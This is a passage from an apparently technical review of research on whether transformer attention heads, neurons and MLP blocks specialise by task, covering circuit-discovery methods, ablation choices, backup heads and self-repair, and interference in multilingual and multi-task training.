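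The evidence that heads in general specialise by task is weaker. At larger circuit sizes, the heads fall mainly outside the shared core, which might suggest specialisation, but addition was the only task for which removing the circuit's exclusive parts had a task-specific effect. Since most tasks need most of the MLP blocks, repeating the test with only the heads from each circuit would help show whether the heads themselves are specialised.

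### Separate neurons, but different ones for each example

In the base Gemma model, the two ARC tasks and the colour task lost 55% to 72% of their accuracy when the neurons in their own circuits were removed, compared with 26% to 31% when other tasks' neurons were removed. Circuit size can't explain this difference for ARC Challenge, because removing its circuit of about 170 neurons, out of 239,616 in the model, did more damage than removing the other five tasks' circuits, which contain about 2,600 on average. The separation is still far from complete, since removing other tasks' neurons also caused a substantial loss.

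Han and colleagues found a similar pattern in much larger models. The most important 0.1% of neurons overlapped by 12.9% between tasks in the same domain and by 3.0% between tasks in different domains. Random sets of that size would overlap by at most 0.1%, so even tasks in different domains share far more neurons than expected by chance. Removing the neurons for one language task lowered accuracy by 20.4% on other language tasks but by less than 0.5% in the other domains.

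Only about 4% of the neurons used on one example recur in the task's neuron circuit. Results from the name task suggest that the circuit describes what the examples have in common. Removing that task's circuit left accuracy unchanged. Li and Subramani also used sparse autoencoders, networks that re-express a model's activity as a small number of active features. Removing the features shared across examples also left accuracy unchanged, but removing each example's own top features made the right name much less likely. They conclude that the shared features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name vary from example to example.

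Some apparently task-specific neurons may therefore be specific to the wording of the prompt. But format can't explain all the differences between neuron circuits. The colour task's circuit barely overlaps with those of the ARC tasks, even though all three tasks use lettered options. The two ARC circuits overlap substantially with each other, as expected for two halves of the same benchmark.

In a single model, the sparse-autoencoder features were about as specific as neurons and needed about a tenth as many units. The gap was 28.3% of full accuracy for the features and 29.7% for the neurons.

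### Why five heads can still carry much of a model's arithmetic

These findings seem to conflict with those of Bair and colleagues, who removed five mathematics heads from the same network, the instruction-tuned Llama-3.2-3B. Its accuracy on plain arithmetic fell from 68.3% to 14.7%, but its average on general tests fell by only 1.3 points. The table compares that experiment with the removal of EAP-IG component circuits.

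| | Bair and colleagues | Li and Subramani |
|---|---|---|
| Parts considered | 672 heads | 672 heads and 28 MLP blocks |
| Parts removed | 5 heads | About 56 to 64 components |
| MLP blocks removed | None | About 17 to 28 |
| Selection | Measured loss of accuracy | Estimated effect on the right answer |
| Universal heads | Excluded | Not excluded |
| Other tasks tested | Four general multiple-choice tests | The other five tasks |

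Whether a circuit appears specific to one task probably depends most on its size and its MLP blocks. Removing about a tenth of a model's components, including most of its MLP blocks, can hide specialisation in a few heads. Li and Subramani found that when circuits contained only 1% of the components, the addition circuit was task-specific in most models. In the Llama models, a circuit of this size for one example contains seven components, typically one head and six MLP blocks, so a small circuit can be specific even when it includes MLP blocks.

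The lists exclude universal heads. In Llama-3.2-3B, removing one of these heads lowers mathematics scores by 66 points, code by 49 and the general tests by 33. If the lists had included them, removing five heads would have looked no more specific than removing a component circuit.

Finally, arithmetic may be unusually easy to localise. It was the exception in both of Li and Subramani's component-level tests, so the two studies agree on the one ability they both tested. Bair and colleagues had much less success with knowledge questions. Removing the five heads they found for biology questions in Llama 3.1 8B lowered accuracy only from 72.5% to 72.0%. ARC also tests knowledge, and it makes up a third of the tasks in the circuit study. A calculation has to take numbers from specific places in the prompt, which a few heads can do, while the knowledge needed for science questions is probably spread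 across many MLP blocks.

### Weak heads and strong heads

The overlap between tasks may also depend on how strong a head has to be to count. Chowdhary, Chin and Chakrabarty (2025), in *K-MSHC*, examined three tasks in Gemma-9B: judging grammar, checking equations, and checking short word problems. They looked for the smallest set of heads H such that any K heads from it can restore a minimum level of performance:

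S(rest of the network + any K heads from H) ≥ S(B) + ε(S(M) − S(B))

M is the full model, B is the model without the heads in its most sensitive layers, and S is a performance score. With K = 10 and ε = 0.25, any ten heads from the set had to recover a quarter of the lost performance.

They repeated the search 20 times and counted how often it selected each head. When they included weaker heads, the sets for grammar and equations overlapped by about 20%. At a stricter cutoff, that overlap fell to about 9%, while equations and word problems overlapped by about 10%. At the strictest cutoff, tasks shared hardly any heads. They conclude that tasks share many weak heads but have their own "super-heads".

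Shorter lists overlap less by chance, so the falling overlap is not evidence that strong heads specialise more, although it would fit a network with a few specialised heads on top of a large shared group. If the three cutoffs keep the top 50%, 25% and 5% of all heads, random lists would overlap by 33%, 14% and 3%. The reported overlaps may even be below chance, perhaps because the search first restricts each task to its own most sensitive layers. Grammar mainly used early layers, whereas word problems used early and middle ones.

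The score S measures how well a simple classifier can separate correct from incorrect examples using the model's final vector. It does not measure the model's accuracy, so a head can affect the score without affecting the model's answers. Chowdhary and colleagues also report that the selected heads varied between runs, and suggest that several circuits may work equally well for one task.

### Two methods, two circuits for the same task

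Li and Subramani found that circuits from two different methods on the same task overlapped less than circuits from one method on two different tasks, which affects every claim about overlap. They measured overlap with the Jaccard index, the number of parts two sets share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. Component circuits for the same task had an average index of only 0.23 when one came from EAP-IG and the other from RelP. Circuits for two different tasks had an average index of 0.56 when both came from EAP-IG. If the circuits are of equal size, they share about 37% of their parts in the first case and about 72% in the second.

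So the choice of method changed the circuit more than the choice of task did. Both figures are well above the 0.05 expected if each set were a random tenth of the components, but much of the overlap between tasks must come from what EAP-IG tends to select, especially MLP blocks. The same could be true of other methods. Merullo and colleagues' 78% comes from path patching, He and Choi's correlations from learned gates, and Li and colleagues' overlaps of 58% to 84% from gradient scores. These numbers are not on a common scale, so comparing them doesn't show whether one pair of tasks shares more than another.

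The disagreement extends to general-purpose heads. All six circuits in Llama-3.2-3B share three heads, but none of these is among the universal heads that Bair and colleagues found in the instruction-tuned version, all of which are in the first two layers. This may be because the scoring formula uses the difference in a head's activation between the two prompts. A head that behaves identically on both scores zero even if the model can't work without it, whereas zero ablation would detect it.

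Search methods agree more on the most important heads than on the others. Bair and colleagues compared four methods on Llama 3.1 8B, all based on measured accuracy. All four found the same two heads for mathematics, and the same single head for each of code, rhyming and swearing. Most of the other heads on the lists of five differed between methods. Claims about the one or two strongest heads are therefore much safer than claims about how much long lists overlap.

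Even a single method can give different circuits for the same task. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) reports that sampling new prompts changes the circuit, and that rephrasing them can change it substantially. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) found that importance scores in GPT-2 Small vary from prompt to prompt even when they are measured exactly rather than estimated from gradients. *CIRCUS* (2026) reports that settings such as the pruning threshold also change the circuit, and proposes keeping the connections that recur across many settings.

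Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, tested whether such differences reflect real specialisation. They extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for a single task, copying a word from earlier in the prompt, and varied only how common the words were. Circuits for rare and common words contained different connections, but connections found with one group of words also improved performance on the others. A core shared by most groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance in every model except the smallest. They call this apparent division between circuits "phantom specialization".

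They also checked that their tests could detect a real difference. They trained small transformers to follow one of two rules, copying from the prompt or answering from memory, and confirmed by ablation that the rules used different components. The tests then found differences in both structure and function. Showing that two tasks use separate mechanisms therefore requires testing each task's circuit on the other task, as well as finding low overlap.

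High overlap is not enough to show a shared mechanism, because two tasks may use the same component differently. Losses measured after ablation are better evidence than lists of shared components, so Li and colleagues' results for BERT still support heavy sharing between MultiNLI and QNLI, even if one doubts their overlap figures.

### An experiment that could decide

Evidence from whole components favours the reuse view, mainly because tasks share MLP blocks, while that from the strongest individual heads favours specialisation for arithmetic and perhaps a few other skills. Evidence from neurons favours specialisation by domain, but it also partly supports the fourth view, since two tasks can use different neurons in the same MLP block. It does not show superposition, because the directions of separate neurons need not overlap.

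To decide between the views, one would have to test the same pair of tasks at every level. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, did this in small recurrent networks trained on 11 cognitive tasks. They learned a change of coordinates

z = Qh = [z_A, z_B, z_rest]

where h is the network's activity and each of the first two blocks has to contain enough information for one task. They then set one block to zero, converted the activity back to the original coordinates, and measured both tasks. If Q can only reorder neurons, the test looks for specialised neurons. If Q can also rotate the activity, it looks for separate directions spread over many neurons.

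For one pair of tasks, in networks with the smooth activation function tanh, ranking neurons by how much they served each task gave a double dissociation score of 0.00. Searching for a better assignment of neurons raised the score only to 0.08, but a rotation gave 0.37 and a more general linear map gave 0.47. The tasks shared neurons but used separate directions. Saha and colleagues also separated grammar from meaning in language models, but they tested this by retrieving similar sentences, so it is still unknown whether removing either set of directions would damage only one ability.

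Researchers could extend the test for a double dissociation within one head to whole heads and single neurons in a jointly trained transformer. At each level, they would choose a set of components for each task, so that removing each set harms its own task by the same amount. If the network is specialised, removing whole heads should be enough to produce a double dissociation. The fourth view predicts one only when researchers remove directions within heads, and the reuse view predicts none at any level.

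The test would need new prompts with different wording, because a dissociation between two templates could look like one between two tasks. It would also need a control that treats random halves of one task as two tasks. A flexible enough Q might appear to separate even those halves, so any dissociation between real tasks would have to be clearly larger.

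## Does harmless removal show that a head is not needed?

Nearly all the evidence for spare capacity comes from removing parts of a network and finding little harm. But a removal can be harmless for several reasons, and not all of them imply that the network has room for a second task.

Suppose a model must choose between two answers, and heads A and B both copy the same clue into the residual stream. Either copy alone is enough for the model to answer correctly. A third head, C, adds nothing that the model uses for this task.

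| Heads removed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| A, B or C alone | 100% |
| A and C, or B and C | 100% |
| A and B | 50% |

Tested one at a time, all three heads look spare. In fact the network can give up only two of them: C, and either A or B. The pair's joint effect exceeds the sum of the single effects by

I_AB = Δ_AB − Δ_A − Δ_B = 50 − 0 − 0 = 50 points

where Δ is the drop in accuracy.

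A and B could be duplicates that both write the clue on every input, or B could be a backup that writes it only when A's copy is missing. In the intact network, an inactive backup looks just like the unused head C. Whether B is a duplicate or a backup hardly matters for capacity, because the network can do without one of the two heads in either case. It matters a great deal for explaining how the network works, because if B is a backup, A alone writes the clue in the intact network and still gets an importance score of zero.

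Scoring heads one at a time can also make a network seem to have fewer spare heads than it has. A study that removes the lowest-scoring heads first would remove both A and B early, and accuracy would collapse even though keeping either one would have prevented it. The 40% of BERT's heads that Michel and colleagues removed together were dispensable as a group, and a better choice of heads might have allowed them to remove more. A long list of heads that are harmless to remove individually, as in the two-task study, is weaker evidence that the heads are not needed.

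### Self-repair

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) measured self-repair, in which later layers make up for a missing part. They tested a 7-billion-parameter model of the Chinchilla family on 1,209 factual prompts, such as an unfinished sentence about the sport Honus Wagner played. They removed one layer at a time by replacing its output with the output it had produced on other prompts.

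For each layer, the researchers compared two effects on the logit of the model's top answer, which is its raw score before conversion to a probability. The direct effect is what the layer's own output adds to the logit. The total effect is how far the logit moves when the layer is removed and later layers have responded. In most layers the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although one would expect it to be at least as large because later layers also lose an input. For example, removing attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute more to the answer.

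Late MLP blocks also responded. They normally lower the logit of the top answer, but lowered it less when the attention layer that had raised it was missing. In the middle of the network, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. The model behaved this way even though it was trained without dropout, a method that randomly switches off parts of a network during training, which an earlier study had suggested as a possible cause.

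When a head is removed, later MLP blocks stop cancelling what it added rather than taking over its work. If a block was cancelling most of the head's output, removing the head barely changes the final answer, because the head contributed little to it.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked at single heads and ordinary text. They removed each head of Pythia-1B in turn on a million tokens, and also tested other models, including members of the GPT-2 and Llama families. They define

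self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE

where Δlogit is the change in the correct token's logit and ΔDE is the change in the head's direct effect. If a head adds 0.5 to the logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the rest of the network has repaired 0.3.

Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but on average it was incomplete, and it varied widely from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original contribution, so the model did better without it.

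Some of the repair came from normalisation. Before producing an answer, the network rescales the residual stream to a standard size. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so rescaling magnifies everything that remains, including other contributions to the right answer. Rushing and Nanda attribute up to about 30% of self-repair to this, but treat the figure as a rough guide. Rescaling can therefore hide the loss of a useful head even when the network has no second copy of it.

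### A documented set of backup heads

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) studied a clear case of backup in GPT-2 Small, where three mover heads do much of the copying on the name task. The intact model scored the right name 2.57 logits above the wrong one. Removing all three heads lowered this margin only to 2.29, because eight backup heads raised their combined contribution from 0.57 to 1.68. When the researchers also held the backups at their original outputs, the margin fell by a further 0.57. Removing all eleven heads did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

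Scores from the intact network can provably miss backup heads entirely. In the proof, a backup head and an irrelevant head have the same activity and gradient, and the same effect when removed alone. They differ only after the main head is gone. This result applies to the gradient scores that many pruning studies use to rank heads.

One method ranks each head by how much its effect grows when a chosen set of heads is removed. It ranked a randomly chosen backup head above a randomly chosen non-backup head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best score computed from the intact network. When three other heads were removed instead, matched to the chosen set for depth and damage caused, the method's figure fell to 40%, so the backups respond to the loss of particular heads rather than to damage in general.

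The method requires knowing which main heads to remove first, so it can't search a network for unknown backups. It also worked less well elsewhere, with the correlation between its ranking and the measured repair averaging only 0.12 across four kinds of mechanism.

### Removing induction heads from larger models

*The Communication Map of a Transformer* (Wang, 2026) found that some larger models can lose their strongest induction heads with little effect, although Rushing and Nanda had remarked that induction heads did not seem to be self-repaired. In Wang's test, a model receives 128 random tokens followed by an exact copy. Its copying advantage is how much better it predicts the copy than the original. Wang used mean ablation to remove the five strongest induction heads, then a larger "community" of heads whose weights suggest that they communicate with each other. The table gives the share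 of the copying advantage that each removal destroyed.

| Model | Five induction heads | Rest of community | Whole community | Heads in community | Random heads outside it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 60.8% | 72.9% | 94.7% | 30 of 144 | 2.4% |
| GPT-2 Medium | 4.7% | 75.4% | 93.4% | 47 of 384 | 2.0% |
| GPT-2 Large | 3.6% | 102.0% | 108.5% | 184 of 720 | 23.9% |
| Pythia-160M | 60.0% | 92.1% | 86.2% | 25 of 144 | 6.9% |
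| Pythia-2.8B | 41.3% | 96.9% | 97.1% | 443 of 1,024 | 2.9% |

A value above 100% means the model predicted the copy worse than the original. GPT-2 Medium gives the clearest result. Its five strongest induction heads look almost unnecessary, yet removing 12% of its heads, selected using the model's weights, eliminates nearly all copying. GPT-2 Large is harder to interpret, because removing its community also made the model much worse at predicting ordinary text.

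In GPT-2 Small, groups of heads behave like the pair in the worked example. Removing one head that attends to the previous token reduced the copying advantage by 1.9%, and removing 24 other non-induction heads from the community reduced it by 13.5%. Removing all 25 together reduced it by 72.9%.

Within both families, the smallest model suffered most from losing five heads. Five heads are a smaller share of a larger network, which may also have more induction heads working at once. Wang measured the model's copying but not how the surviving heads responded, so the results don't show whether those heads are duplicates or backups. *Start Making Sense(s)* (Rivière and Trott, 2025) found a similar difference in the ability to interpret ambiguous words from context. Removing heads that attend from an ambiguous word such as "lamb" to a clue such as "marinated" impaired this ability more in Pythia-14M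 than in Pythia-410M.

### Causal head gating

Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Head Gating*, removed many heads at once and let training decide which. They multiplied each head's output by a gate G between 0 and 1, froze the model's weights, and adjusted only the gates to minimise

−Σ log P(y | x; G) − λ Σ σ⁻¹(G)

The first term is small when the gated model predicts the target text y well from the prompt x. In the second term, σ⁻¹ is the inverse of the sigmoid function, clipped at its extremes. This term pushes every gate towards 1 when λ is positive and towards 0 when λ is negative. The push is weak, so it mainly affects gates that make no difference to the task.

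The researchers first fitted the gates with λ = 0. From that starting point they fitted them twice more, with a positive λ to get G⁺ and a negative λ to get G⁻. This gives three classes:

- A facilitating head stays open even under pressure to close, so its score is G⁻.
- An interfering head stays closed even under pressure to open, so its score is 1 − G⁺.
- An irrelevant head follows the pressure both times, so its score is G⁺ × (1 − G⁻).

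As a check, heads were switched on and off in order of each score. Removing facilitating heads made the right text less likely, removing interfering heads made it more likely, and removing irrelevant heads changed little.

In the worked example, heads A and B would both stay open under the first pressure. Under the second, one would close, and the other would stay open because the task would then need it. The method would label the open head facilitating and the closed one irrelevant. Which head closes would be random, so repeating the fit should sometimes swap the labels.

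Nam and colleagues fitted the gates ten times for each task in four Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. In the table, a head belongs to a class if its score is at least 0.5. The last two columns give the range across models.

| Task | Irrelevant | Facilitating | Facilitating in all ten runs | Facilitating in at least one run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax | 63.0% | 25.6% | 0.7–1.5% | 68–73% |
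| Commonsense | 64.6% | 27.4% | 3.0–18.7% | 57–75% |
| Mathematics | 39.0% | 52.6% | 18–38% | 74–81% |

The 18.7% for commonsense comes from the 8-billion-parameter model, while the other three models stayed below 5%. Across all tasks, 84% of heads were facilitating or interfering in at least one run. Nearly two-thirds of the heads look irrelevant to syntax in a typical run, but only about 30% facilitate it in none of the ten runs, and about 1% facilitate it in all ten.

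Unstable fitting could produce some of this variation even if the network has no real alternatives. But the choice of heads is not random. If each syntax run picked 26% of the heads at random, about 95% of heads would be facilitating in at least one of ten runs, and almost none would be in all ten. In fact, about 70% are facilitating at least once and 1% every time, which suggests that some heads are much more likely to be chosen than others. The choice is far more consistent for mathematics, perhaps because the target texts are worked solutions that need language, reasoning and notation as well as calculation.

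Whether a head interferes also depends on the other heads. For syntax, more than half the heads interfered in at least one of the ten runs, but almost none interfered in all ten. The head that harmed BoolQ in the two-task study may also have done so only in combination with certain other heads.

### Several circuits for one task

Nam and colleagues conclude that a model contains several sufficient sub-circuits with low overlap. By their counts, 26% of heads facilitate syntax in an average run, and 70% do so in at least one run. Two runs must therefore share, on average, between about a third and three-quarters of their facilitating heads. Random sets of the same size would share about a quarter, so low overlap is possible but not certain. The sub-circuits also share all the MLP blocks, which the method leaves intact.

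Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, directly measured overlap between sets of connections linking components in GPT-2. They searched for a small set that does the name task with every other connection set to zero, then searched again with a penalty for reusing connections from the first set. The two sets had 1,158 and 1,289 connections, about 4% of the total each, and the model gave the right answer every time with either set. They shared 96 connections, or 4.1% of those in either set, which is very little but still about twice the overlap expected by chance.

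Chen and colleagues argue that such circuits are already active in normal operation, unlike backups that become active only after a failure. But in their experiments, removing either circuit from the full model lowered accuracy to about 46%, even though nearly all of the other circuit remained. So a circuit that works alone does not necessarily keep the model working when the other is removed. The search had favoured circuits whose removal lowered accuracy. It may also have combined connections into routes that the intact model doesn't use, since there were more than 30,000 to choose from.

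A separate test involved three connections that form a single path through one head. Removing any one left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, while removing any two lowered it to about 31%. This resembles the worked example, but it is puzzling because the connections lie one after another, so cutting any one should break the path just as cutting two does.

If a task has several sufficient circuits, whether a head is needed depends on which other heads remain. This gives the spare-capacity view some support, because having more ways to do each task makes it more likely that two tasks can use circuits with little or no overlap. But training does not select for the arrangement with the least overlap.

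If a model has several circuits that are each sufficient for a task, that would also explain why repeated searches can return different circuits for the same task. This variation weakens some evidence for specialisation. Heads that appear in every run are better evidence. Mathematics has many such heads, which fits Bair and colleagues' finding that a few heads do much of a model's arithmetic.

A search can also test directly whether two abilities can be separated. In Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, Nam and colleagues fitted one set of gates to preserve accuracy on tasks when the prompt gives examples and destroy it when the prompt gives instructions. On forming plurals, a task left out of the fitting, these gates lowered accuracy with examples only from 98% to 92%, but lowered accuracy with instructions from 98% to 0%. Gates fitted for the opposite aim lowered accuracy with examples to 0%, but also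 lowered accuracy with instructions to 21%. The two abilities can therefore be partly separated, but the normal model may still use many of the same heads for both.

### Zero, mean and resample ablation

The result of removing a head also depends on what replaces its output. Zero ablation removes the head's average output, which later layers may rely on as a constant, while mean ablation keeps it. Resample ablation replaces the head's output with its output on another input, so later layers receive a realistic signal with the wrong content.

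Zero ablation can make a head look more important than it is. If later layers depend on a constant that the head supplies, removing it lowers performance even when the head carried no information about the input. Wang used mean ablation for this reason. A designer could replace such a head with a fixed bias equal to its average output, so mean ablation is the better test of whether the network needs the head.

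Zero ablation can also hide a head's importance. When Rushing and Nanda removed one head of Pythia-160M on the tokens where it contributed most, normalisation magnified the remaining signals on 100% of those tokens with zero ablation, 99% with mean ablation and 91% with resample ablation. For another head, zero ablation sometimes raised the correct token's logit even though the head had been helping. Micheli and colleagues used zero ablation, so a similar effect could explain part of the gain on BoolQ after they removed a head. Repeating the removal with mean ablation would test this.

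Resample ablation keeps the residual stream closest to its normal size, but results from a single replacement are noisy, so McGrath and colleagues used 15 replacement prompts. Content from another prompt can also push later layers toward a wrong answer, so a drop in performance may come partly from that content and not only from losing the head's original output. If the replacement comes from a very similar prompt, the test can understate the head's effect, because it leaves in place whatever the two prompts have in common.

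The choice of ablation can greatly change the size of a circuit. Chen and colleagues ran the same automated search on the name task with the same threshold but two kinds of ablation. The search kept an average of 2,195 connections with zero ablation and 353 with values from altered prompts. The smaller circuits were also slightly more accurate, at 90.8% compared with 87.5%.

### What a sound removal study needs

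Studying spare capacity requires removing heads in groups, because removing them one at a time can't reveal duplicates or backups. Testing every pair in a network with 144 heads takes 10,296 evaluations, which is practical for a model as small as RoBERTa-base. Testing larger groups requires a search method such as causal head gating. The sparse regression that Bair and colleagues used takes less compute but usually misses pairs of heads that can replace each other.

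Each group also needs random controls of the same size, preferably with the same number of heads in each layer. In Wang's results for GPT-Neo-125M, a model similar in size to GPT-2 Small, removing the community of 32 heads destroyed 101% of the copying advantage. Removing 32 random heads from outside the community still destroyed 64%, so this model is fragile whichever heads are removed. Matching by layer becomes difficult when a group takes up most of a layer. In Pythia-2.8B, half of the heads in the layer-matched control came from the community itself, and removing that control destroyed 90.5% of the advantage.

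The main result should hold under both mean and resample ablation. If it appears only under zero ablation, the cause may be the loss of the head's average output or the change in scale. Researchers should also repeat the search for heads, not just the final measurement. Even in ten independent runs, a head that belongs to a tenth of the sufficient circuits has a 35% chance of never appearing. Repeating the training would also show whether the pattern is specific to one network or comes from the training method.

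For the two-task model, one could search repeatedly for small sets of heads that are sufficient for BoolQ or for SQuAD 2.0, then choose the two sets, one for each task, that overlap most. One could then remove all heads outside those two sets and measure both tasks on new questions. If both scores stayed close to those of the intact network, the removed heads would be spare for these two tasks, even if some had been active before removal.

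## Is sharing free of cost in large models?

All five explanations assume that a joint model loses little compared with single-task models. The losses so far were small, from a fraction of a point on He and Choi's linguistic tasks to about three points on BoolQ and five on CoLA. None of those models had more than 355 million parameters. Whether larger models avoid these losses depends on what one compares them with.

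Sharing could be called free if the joint model matches a single-task model of the same size. A second definition requires the joint model to match a single-task model that used as much compute on the task, regardless of either model's size. Under the strictest definition, no attainable specialist, such as a fine-tuned copy of the joint model, does better on the task.

The evidence supports the claim about equal size when the model is large relative to the task's data. At equal compute, sharing neither helps nor hurts much. General models fall short of the best specialist models, but it is much less clear that sharing is the reason. Most of this evidence comes from multilingual training, in which each language counts as a task.

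### Models of the same size

In *On Negative Interference in Multilingual Models*, Wang, Lipton and Tsvetkov (2020) pretrained small transformers (8 layers, width 512) on Wikipedia text, some in a single language and others in English plus one of six other languages. After fine-tuning, the single-language models did better on average at finding named entities (86.9 against 84.7), labelling parts of speech (91.4 against 88.4) and answering questions (62.0 against 58.6). All the models trained for the same number of steps, so the bilingual ones also had less training in each language.

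Swahili, which had only 200,000 sentences, was the exception and gained slightly from sharing. To test whether scarce data was the reason, the researchers cut the French text to 100,000 sentences. The bilingual model then scored 83.2 on named entities, compared with 81.7 for the French-only model. With all the data, the bilingual model had scored lower, at 86.5 compared with 88.0. But scarce data doesn't guarantee a gain, since Telugu had 300,000 sentences and lost almost six points on the same task.

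Giving each language its own MLP blocks raised the bilingual average on named entities from 84.7 to 86.5, while giving each its own attention layers raised it only to 84.8. The languages therefore seem to interfere with each other mainly in the MLP blocks, which many of the head-removal studies left untouched. Part of the improvement may come from the extra parameters. The separate blocks also removed most of the transfer between languages. They lowered the average score from 57.4 to 13.8 when Wang and colleagues fine-tuned on one language and tested on another.

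These models were all of one size. Shaham, Elbayad and colleagues (2022), in *Causes and Cures for Interference in Multilingual Translation*, varied the size and measured the effect of joint training on translation from English into a language t by

I_t = (L_bi − L_multi) / L_bi

where L_bi is the test loss of a model that learned only this language pair, and L_multi is the loss of an equally large model that learned several. A negative value means interference and a positive one means transfer. The table shows what happened when 15 million English–Spanish sentence pairs made up a fifth of the training data.

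| Parameters | Width | Heads per layer | Effect on English–Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 million | 256 | 4 | Severe interference |
| 44 million | 512 | 8 | Severe interference |
| 176 million | 1,024 | 16 | No interference |
| 704 million | 2,048 | 32 | Clear gain |

All four models had the same number of layers, so depth can't explain the change. But the wider models also had more heads and more parameters, so the result fits both the spare-capacity view and the views based on width.

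The effect of model size depended on the amount of data. With 15.2 million Spanish pairs, the 176-million-parameter model stopped benefiting from other languages and began to do worse at the same mixture as the 44-million-parameter model did with 3.8 million. The largest model benefited most when Spanish was scarce. With 3.8 million Spanish pairs and 32 times as much data in other languages, its loss was over 10% lower than that of the model trained only on Spanish. With the amount of other data held constant, the number of other languages and their similarity to Spanish made little difference, except when there were very few Spanish examples.

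Interference also depends on how often each language appears in training. Many multilingual models sample a language with probability proportional to

(share of the data)^(1/T)

With T = 1, a language with 1% of the data makes up 1% of the training examples. With T = 5, a common setting at the time, it would make up about 29% if there were only one other language. In a small model, this helps the rare language at the expense of the common one. In the two larger models, values of 3 or more clearly hurt performance, and 1 or 2 was often better for both rare and common languages. Shaham and colleagues suggest that some earlier reports of severe interference may come from a poor choice of T.

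### Scaling studies since 2025

Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, fitted a formula for the cost of adding languages, as part of a study with 774 training runs and models of up to 8 billion parameters. If K languages have equal shares of the data, the loss on each is

L = L₀ + A · K^0.11 / N^α + B · K^(−0.04) / D^β

where N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of text per language, and the other letters are constants. Going from one language to four multiplies the term for model size by 1.16 and the term for data by 0.95. The first change is the cost of sharing a limited network, and the second is the benefit of transfer.

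Sharing hurts performance less as the model grows, and it helps most when each language has little text. This fits the experiment with reduced French data and the switch from interference to gain in the translation models. It also implies that sharing still hurts a large model slightly if every language has plenty of text, because transfer then adds little.

A second study, *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining* (Foroutan, Teiletche et al., 2025), found that models trained on English and 400 other languages predicted English almost as well as models trained on English and 25 others. Each model had 3 billion parameters and was trained on 100 billion tokens, 40 billion of them English. When the other languages kept their natural shares of the data, the loss on English was 2.678 with both 25 and 400 languages. When rare languages appeared more often than that,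 the loss rose from 2.675 to 2.707, which the researchers attribute to noisier text. No model in this comparison was trained on English alone, so the result doesn't show how adding the first 25 languages affects English.

Another of their experiments comes closer to a single-task comparison. They kept the other languages at 90 billion tokens and added English text until it made up 60% of the data. The loss on the other languages hardly changed, in models with 1.1 billion parameters or with 3 billion. Adding a large new task therefore did little harm, as long as the amount of data for the old tasks stayed the same.

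*There is No Theoretical Curse of Multilinguality For Embedding Space Structure* (2026) proves that the capacity needed to represent languages well grows only with the logarithm of their number. But in the paper's experiments, performance declines as languages are added, by an amount that varies with data, compute and the method of evaluation. As with superposition, a result about how much a space can hold doesn't show that training will find such an arrangement, or that the network can compute with it.

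There is less evidence for tasks other than languages, and it is mixed. *A Unified Structured Query Understanding Framework for Industrial Semantic Search* (2026) reports an F1 of 0.924 for extracting locations from search queries after multi-task fine-tuning, compared with 0.885 after training on that task alone. *MoEMB* (2026) reports the opposite for models that represent images and text as vectors, with general models doing worse than specialists. The paper attributes this to limited capacity, because the gradients of different tasks hardly conflicted.

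Gains and losses can also cancel within a single task. *To Mix or To Merge* (2026) compares a model trained by reinforcement learning on several domains with one trained the same way on mathematics alone. On the 30 problems of a 2025 competition, with 64 attempts at each, the multi-domain model did better on 16, worse on 11 and equally well on three. A split this uneven would often arise by chance even if training on several domains had no overall effect.

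### A tiny model with twelve languages

Rahbar (2026), in *The Curse of Multilinguality in Lexical Normalization*, tested the opposite extreme, a model with only 1.49 million parameters and no pretraining. The task was to turn informal spellings such as "tmrw" into standard words. Rahbar trained the same network on every number of languages from one to twelve, in 390 runs, and scored it by the share of the possible improvement over leaving the text alone:

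ERR = (accuracy − accuracy of copying) / (1 − accuracy of copying)

The average over ten languages was 0.312 when training on one language, 0.316 on two and 0.191 on all twelve, 40% below the peak. English fell from 0.384 to 0.088. Rahbar left out Spanish and Italian because the model harmed results on both more than it helped, but the decline is just as clear with them included.

Pooling languages also increases the total amount of data, so Rahbar repeated the experiment with a fixed data budget. The fall grew to 52%. This shows that the larger pool of data did not cause the decline, but it doesn't show that the languages compete for parameters. With twelve languages, a fixed budget leaves each with about a twelfth as much data as it would have alone. Without the fixed budget, the limit of 8,000 training steps allows at most 58 passes over the English data alone, but only seven over all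 twelve datasets. Rahbar acknowledges that the design can't separate the effect of limited capacity from that of reduced training on each language.

Another possible cause is that the model apparently receives no language label. It reads one word at a time, using a vocabulary of characters and a few control symbols. In English, "u" should usually become "you", but in Dutch it is already correct, and even a very large network could not give both answers to the same input. Shaham and colleagues, by contrast, put a language label on every sentence. Repeating the experiment with such a label, several model sizes and equal training per language would show how much of the decline remains.

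### The same compute per task

A joint model divides its training between tasks, so comparing it with a single-task model trained for just as long puts it at a disadvantage. OpenAI corrected for this in 2022 when it compared Whisper models that learned only English speech recognition with models that also learned other languages and translation. English recognition took 65% of the computing power in joint training, so OpenAI counted only that share of the joint models' training compute.

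Even with this correction, joint training hurt small models trained with moderate compute. But the joint models improved faster with scale, and the largest did better than the English-only models. They were still slightly ahead without the correction, even though the English-only models used all their compute on one task. This is good evidence that large models can gain from sharing, although English was by far the largest task in the mixture and the comparison doesn't show how joint training affected the smaller tasks.

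Longpre and colleagues made a similar comparison for pairs of languages, using models with 2 billion parameters. Their transfer score is

−(D_bi − 2·D_mono) / D_mono

where D_mono is the number of tokens on which they trained a single-language model, and D_bi is the number a bilingual model needs to reach the same loss. The bilingual model spends half its tokens on each language. A score of zero therefore means that it needs exactly as much text in the target language as the single-language model does, and a negative score means that it needs more.

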